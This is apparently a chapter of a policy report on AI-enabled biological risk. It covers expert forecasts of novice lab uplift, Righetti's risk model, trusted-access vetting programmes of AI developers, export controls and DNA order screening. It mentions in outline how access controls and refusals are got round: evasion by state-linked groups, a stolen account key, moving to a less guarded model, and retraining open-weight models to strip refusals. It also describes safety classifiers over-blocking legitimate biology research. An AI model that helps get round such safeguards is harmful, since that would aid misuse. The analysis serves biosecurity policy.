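The Active Site trial let the institute check some forecasts within months. Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

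| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents' forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest on both rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. With so few people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the random resamples Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

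The virologists, who knew the work best, expected far more beginners to succeed than actually did. Critics sometimes suspect scientists of the opposite error, exaggerating how hard their work is. The virologists may have forgotten what it was like to be new, or pictured students with a teacher beside them.

Forecasts that are more accurate about success rates can still be less accurate about uplift. The virologists' two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that models would double it. The observed rate was slightly lower with models than without, so the virologists were closer on uplift. But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so it cannot show that the superforecasters were wrong about uplift.

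Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, including ten superforecasters and no virologists, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small shift seems right because the trial's result was so uncertain.

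The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. In the first survey, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's answers and the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift would roughly double the estimated risk. The estimate would rise to 1.3% if half the novices succeeded.

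These answers are more coherent than those in the earlier study. If the risk from novices grows in proportion to their success rate and the rest of the risk stays fixed, the rise to 0.7% implies that novices account for about a third of today's risk. A tenfold increase in their success rate would then bring the total to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents chose. The other two thirds of today's risk would come from sources such as trained people, state programmes and laboratory accidents, which the question also covered. If this is what the respondents believe, student vetting that kept every untrained person from learning dangerous skills would still leave most of the risk.

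The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one successful person in a group of 77. They gave these forecasts before the reanalysis of the trial showed how often the mid-2025 models had recommended the wrong materials. Forecasters who underestimated progress on written tests may also be underestimating how much models will help novices.

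### Righetti's model

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (GovAI, 2025) breaks the question into six inputs, whereas asking for a single probability leaves people to do most of the reasoning in their heads. He considers only individuals and very small groups who might make a virus and start an epidemic, defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people. The inputs are the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also get materials and avoid the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

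In his main scenario, Righetti assumes that AI models pass two tests. In the first, a randomized controlled trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus in a laboratory rises from 1% to 11%. In the second, models help such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, before any new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

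The table shows the calculation with his central figures for each of the three types of people in the model. His simulations used the full range of each input and gave slightly lower totals of capable people (89,000 before and 981,000 after).

| Type of person | Capable now | Capable with AI | Share of risk now | Share of risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 74% | 21% |
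| 20 million science and engineering graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 19% | 60% |
| 200 million others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 6% | 18% |

Righetti's inputs allow a rough estimate of the coverage problem. If a government could vet every biologist with a doctorate so well that none of them ever attacked, it would remove about three quarters of the present risk from lone attackers, but only a fifth of the risk in his AI scenario. The remaining risk would grow from about 0.04% a year now to 0.9% in that scenario. No government vets biologists that well, and the calculation leaves out states and larger groups.

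If only the extra graduates' laboratory success changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.5%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the biologists' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold, which brings the figure to about 0.7%. The rest of the rise to the headline result comes from his assumption that the graduates and the others would be twice as likely to try, since more people might attempt something they thought they could finish. Help with planning doesn't change the result, because he assumes that it would only make up for the lower average ability of the newly capable people.

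Dividing the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year by the extra 0.85 percentage points of risk gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, whereas Righetti's input is about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The figures probably differ because the published results are medians from many simulations, and a few enormous epidemics raise the average well above the median. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same added risk would mean about 21,000 extra deaths a year.

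Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti deliberately invited people with different views, including sceptics such as Vogel. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range of estimates was higher than another's.

### How many people would try

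Righetti finds it hardest to estimate the share of capable people who would spend at least a month trying to make such a weapon in a given year. His central estimate for biologists with doctorates is 0.3 per million, but his range runs from 0.03 to 3. This hundredfold range is far larger than the sevenfold effect he attributes to AI.

History gives little guidance on how often people would attempt an epidemic attack. Righetti counts about two past plotters with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with known plots to assassinate American presidents gives a rate nearly ten times higher. Police may also keep foiled plots quiet. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told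 him the true number was more than ten a year.

If every group were ten times as willing to try, the risk would be ten times as high both with and without AI, so the model is better evidence of how much AI might multiply the risk than of how large the risk is. But the multiple depends on which groups are most willing to try, and Righetti and Amodei make opposite assumptions about this. Amodei fears that AI will give a skilled person's abilities to people who are more likely to want to kill. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, and thirty times as likely as everyone else, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success.

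If the three groups were equally willing to attack, AI would multiply the risk about eighteenfold rather than sevenfold, but vetting trained biologists would have been of little use against lone attackers even before AI. If the biologists were instead a hundred times as willing as the graduates and three hundred times as willing as the others, AI would multiply the risk less than threefold, and vetting would still cover most of it after AI had helped everyone else. Laboratory trials measure only ability, so they can't settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

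Willingness and ability to attack may also rise together. Righetti finds that expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 if one in a million graduates were willing to attack. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. Both could rise if, as Amodei worries, a notorious attack inspired copycats after models had already increased people's ability.

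### Forecasts without feedback

Experts who forecast a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15% or 1.0% won't get the next-day feedback that helps weather forecasters improve. If the true risk were 1.0%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would still be about 90%, compared with 98.5% if it were 0.15%. Even a century without an epidemic would be only about 2.4 times as likely at the lower figure, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

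The studies share people and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Bridget Williams worked on the tournament analysis and the follow-up survey, and helped Righetti run his own survey. The institute recommended his five superforecasters because of their answers in its 2025 study. His reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Righetti accepted this risk so that his reviewers would be better informed. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a study of forecasts in public health, lists anchoring and overconfidence among the biases that can make expert predictions less accurate.

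AI forecasts could provide another opinion, though not a fully independent one if the models have learned from the same experts' writing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models and covers dangers including human-caused epidemics. In September 2026 the combined forecast was a 6% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050, three times the figure from the institute's expert panel, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. A model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known.

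*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, says that checking AI-made estimates against real outcomes remains an unresolved challenge. It adds that comparing them with human estimates does not solve this, because groups of human experts disagree so much.

Forecasters get more feedback from intermediate questions than from the final probability. Williams suggests asking them about things that people can count within a few years, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen orders voluntarily or the number of new virology graduates. For personnel-based controls, it would also be useful to ask how often novices with current models succeed in a repeated trial, and how many attempted attacks police know about but have not made public. Governments can find the second number more easily than outside researchers can, and Righetti thinks their private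 information may be the best chance of narrowing his most uncertain input.

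## Vetting the users of AI models and controlling materials

A third position accepts that a model can do some of an expert adviser's work, and holds that the checks once applied to experts and their students should apply to people who want to consult the model. AI developers are among its main supporters, and Anthropic and OpenAI now put it into practice through trusted-user programmes.

Vetting users controls who has access to a model instead of who has the skill, and access is easier to control. A physicist who loses a security clearance still has years of practice, whereas a developer can cut off a user within minutes. The user does keep whatever they have already learned or built. The developer can also record every question, which no government could do for conversations between colleagues in a laboratory.

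### The programmes in late 2026

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for either life sciences or cybersecurity. The two versions cost the same, so vetting rather than price limits who gets Mythos. Approved biologists still work under some safeguards, though looser ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

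For most scientists, the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is small. They scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But the safeguards may block most of a virologist's work. As of August 2026, the earlier Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Opus 5 can still help a good deal, and it drafted the grant application in one of Anthropic's misuse cases.

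OpenAI has two levels of access. Organisations apply to use its mainline models for biological work through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that only selected business customers could use GPT-Rosalind. By June, OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who work on pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026).

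An organisation that wants the mainline models must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. OpenAI asks it to confirm that it has ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate" and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an organisation using GPT-Rosalind may give access only to staff with a defined and approved need, and the application includes a check of government identity documents.

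The table compares OpenAI's biology programme with two of the government checks on people.

| | Q clearance | Pathogen access | OpenAI's biology access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes the check | Each person | Each person, and the laboratory registers | The organisation, plus the applicant's identity |
| Who decides | Department of Energy | Federal Select Agent Program, after an FBI records check | OpenAI |
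| What approval opens | Classified matter and nuclear material | Listed pathogens and toxins | Help with approved biological research |
| After a refusal | The person can ask for a hearing | The person can appeal | The published terms mention no appeal |

The biggest difference, in the first row, is that OpenAI mainly checks the institution and leaves it to supervise its own staff. This is cheaper, and an employer probably knows its staff better than OpenAI could. However, it offers little protection against a trusted insider. If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters while working at an army biodefence laboratory, which would presumably satisfy most of OpenAI's conditions. He had also passed the government's checks, so vetting individuals is no guarantee either.

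### Why developers want to know who is asking

The main argument for these programmes is that a safety classifier can use only the text of a request, and in biology an innocent request can look the same as a dangerous one. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the organism the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe a project in the same words as an honest researcher, so a better classifier would not remove the ambiguity.

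Classifiers have improved on easier requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It lets through many more everyday questions about health and education, but it still blocks dual-use research because Anthropic could not find a way to separate good projects from bad ones based on the text.

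Information about users can help identify dangerous ones when the text of their requests cannot. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who want dual-use help means harm, and that a vetting programme approves 95% of honest applicants and 10% of dangerous ones. About one in 95,000 approved users would then mean harm, roughly 90% less than the rate among applicants. But the programme would also turn away about 550 honest researchers for every dangerous person it stopped, and this ratio gets worse as dangerous applicants become rarer.

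*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion from its five biology cases that safe access will require "account and institutional signals" as well as stored data that can reveal misuse. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, and in that case someone used a model's answers to train another model. This is only weak evidence that restricted access works, since Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology blocked and few organisations had Mythos.

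### Who gets refused

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers as soon as Fable 5 came out, when they learned that Anthropic would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page about access for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some people doing beneficial research. If the best models speed up research as much as their developers claim, a refusal could put a laboratory well behind its competitors.

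A private company with its own interests decides which users to approve. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It has a commercial reason to approve large customers, and a legal and reputational reason to refuse unusual ones. A government vetting office has biases too, but in a democracy a minister can be made to answer for it, as happened in the British debate on student vetting. A company could reduce this problem by publishing how many applicants it refuses and why, and by letting an outside panel hear appeals.

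Small laboratories find OpenAI's conditions hardest to meet. OpenAI's insider controls include "separation of duties", meaning that no one person should hold all the powers needed to misuse a system. A university or drug company can arrange this easily, but a start-up with three scientists has few people to divide the duties among. Customers must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise when their access is used in breach of the terms, which a small firm may be unable to afford. OpenAI accepts supervised scientific education as a purpose, so students at an approved institution could benefit, but an amateur in a community laboratory would probably struggle to qualify.

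Nationality also matters, but AI companies and governments treat it differently. The British scheme vets foreign students and researchers individually and approves most of them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Gounder notes. A vaccine researcher there cannot apply, however good their reasons. OpenAI's published conditions for biology access don't mention the nationality of individual users, so a Chinese scientist at an approved American university might be able to use a model that a colleague in Shanghai could not.

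A blanket refusal gives honest scientists a reason to evade the rules, and their evasion helps to hide anyone with worse motives. Anthropic says that state-linked groups of concern "routinely evade our access controls". This is a reason both to strengthen checks and to doubt them, because checks on institutions, like access controls, depend on finding out who someone is. Much of what OpenAI requires is a signed statement, which a front organisation could provide. A foreign intelligence service would hardly worry about being sued for breach of contract.

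Stronger identity checks also burden legitimate users. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes a policy under which the company could ask consumers for a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, or facial measurements. The policy exempts business customers, who may face other checks. This exemption matters because one of Anthropic's biology cases involved a platform serving dozens of scientists, and a developer may never deal directly with the individual users of such a platform.

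Attackers can also steal access to a genuine account. In a separate criminal case, Anthropic found that hackers had used a stolen key to a victim's AI service for about three weeks. OpenAI's 24-hour rule should shorten such misuse, but only once the organisation notices the theft.

### Models that no developer can vet

Vetting also fails if applicants can get equally good help elsewhere without applying. In the virus case where Claude refused to help, the group took its request to another model with weaker safeguards, according to Gounder. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. Developers could in principle agree on common rules for models that they run themselves, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see users' questions or check who they are, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

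The value of vetting therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at roughly four to eight months in late 2025. The evidence on biology is older. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. Even that copy did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

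If open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months, those of December 2026 should do about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test as the leading closed models of April 2026, when GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who had taken the test. Even if they trail by a year and a half, they should score close to o3, which beat 94% of the virologists. The gap in biology could be wider, because some developers may leave sensitive material out of the training data. But for the kind of advice the test measures, vetting users probably gives months of protection rather than years.

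Those months could still be valuable, because they give suppliers and health authorities some time to respond to new abilities, and a model that can run a long project may be far more dangerous than one that only answers questions well. Vetting is weakest for abilities that closed models acquired some time ago, such as troubleshooting a standard method, and a novice is most likely to need these older abilities.

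Because nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model, some scientists want to restrict its training data. Axios reports that an international group of more than 100 researchers has called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. Only people who had passed a check could access the data, somewhat as with pathogen samples. This would work best for new measurements that few laboratories hold, and hardly at all for knowledge already in textbooks and journals. Bettelheim and Owens also report that academic researchers have warned that developers often release specialised biological models without even basic safety assessments.

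### A model as controlled technology

In June 2026 the American government briefly applied export controls to two AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used the controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the restrictions required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The deemed-export rule similarly restricts sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States.

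Anthropic apologised to its customers and said that Mythos 5 was unavailable. It probably could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so a rule about some users became a ban for all. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations and trusted partners. Anthropic restored it to a first set of these organisations only after the government had approved, so for a time the state helped decide who could use the model.

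The controls had more to do with hacking than with biological weapons. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. The episode shows that a government can force a developer to withdraw a closed model at short notice. The same order would have had little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

An executive order in the same month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models for weeks may not feel free to refuse. The administration has declined to publish information on how the framework works, so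 scientists cannot tell whether officials consider biology or what standard they apply.

Several specialists want a formal system instead. Gounder quotes Inglesby's objection that no American policy requires developers to have their models evaluated for biological risks to national security. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to set safety standards, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A mandatory review would determine whether a model could be sold, but someone would still have to decide which scientists could use the restricted version.

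Older rules on advice between people might already cover some of a model's answers. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports defines technical assistance to include instruction, advice and the transfer of skills, whether given electronically or in person. The definition does not clearly require a human to compose the advice, and the company that runs the model could count as the provider. However, the duty to obtain permission generally arises when the provider knows, or the authorities have told it, that the help is for a weapon or certain other military uses. A company with millions of users rarely knows that a particular user has such a purpose.

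American export law is also hard to apply to AI models because it mostly excludes published information. A model may combine a hundred published facts into advice that nobody has printed, and a regulator would have to decide whether that advice counts as published. If it does, the law would not cover the most useful thing a model offers. Treating the advice as unpublished might require a company to get a licence for ordinary scientific conversations with foreigners, a rule that would be nearly impossible to administer.

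Vetting could make this legal question more pressing. A developer that has read a customer's research plan and checked the customer's affiliation would find it harder to claim ignorance if the work turned out to serve a weapons programme. The risk of greater liability might encourage companies to refuse doubtful applicants or to ask fewer questions.

### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on materials avoid much of this trouble because they do not depend on whether the advice came from a professor, a library or a chatbot. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it, and they can refuse suspicious orders. Even a virus designed by AI, such as the one a Stanford team reported in August 2026, starts as a file that somebody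 has to turn into physical DNA.

Screening also maintains its coverage better than personnel vetting as the number of capable people grows. In the earlier example, vetting's coverage fell from 90% to 9% once AI models had made many more people capable. A rule that covered 90% of DNA orders would still cover 90% if ten times as many people placed orders, but the number of dangerous orders in the unscreened 10% would rise tenfold.

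A dangerous customer who expects to be refused has good reason to look for a supplier that does not screen orders, so a few careless suppliers can make much of the others' screening ineffective. This is the main argument for making screening compulsory. Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute included a legal requirement to screen among the measures they thought would remove most of the added risk.

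Many large DNA suppliers screen voluntarily, but the law does not yet generally require it. A 2024 American framework directed federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but placed no general duty on the suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

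Screening also has technical limits. Researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens warn that AI tools can produce sequences that screening software fails to recognise, so suppliers will have to keep improving their software. When the software flags an order, a person must judge whether the customer has a good reason for it. The supplier then faces the same problem as OpenAI or Anthropic, because honest researchers and dangerous ones give the same explanation. But the supplier can hold back a physical product until it has an answer, and very few customers order sequences from dangerous organisms, whereas an AI developer has to judge far more conversations, usually within seconds.

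Someone who already has the organism may not need to order its DNA. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's cases probably had samples, and so might never have placed an order that a supplier could refuse. The relevant material controls for a laboratory that already has samples are the rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, which depend on the national government.
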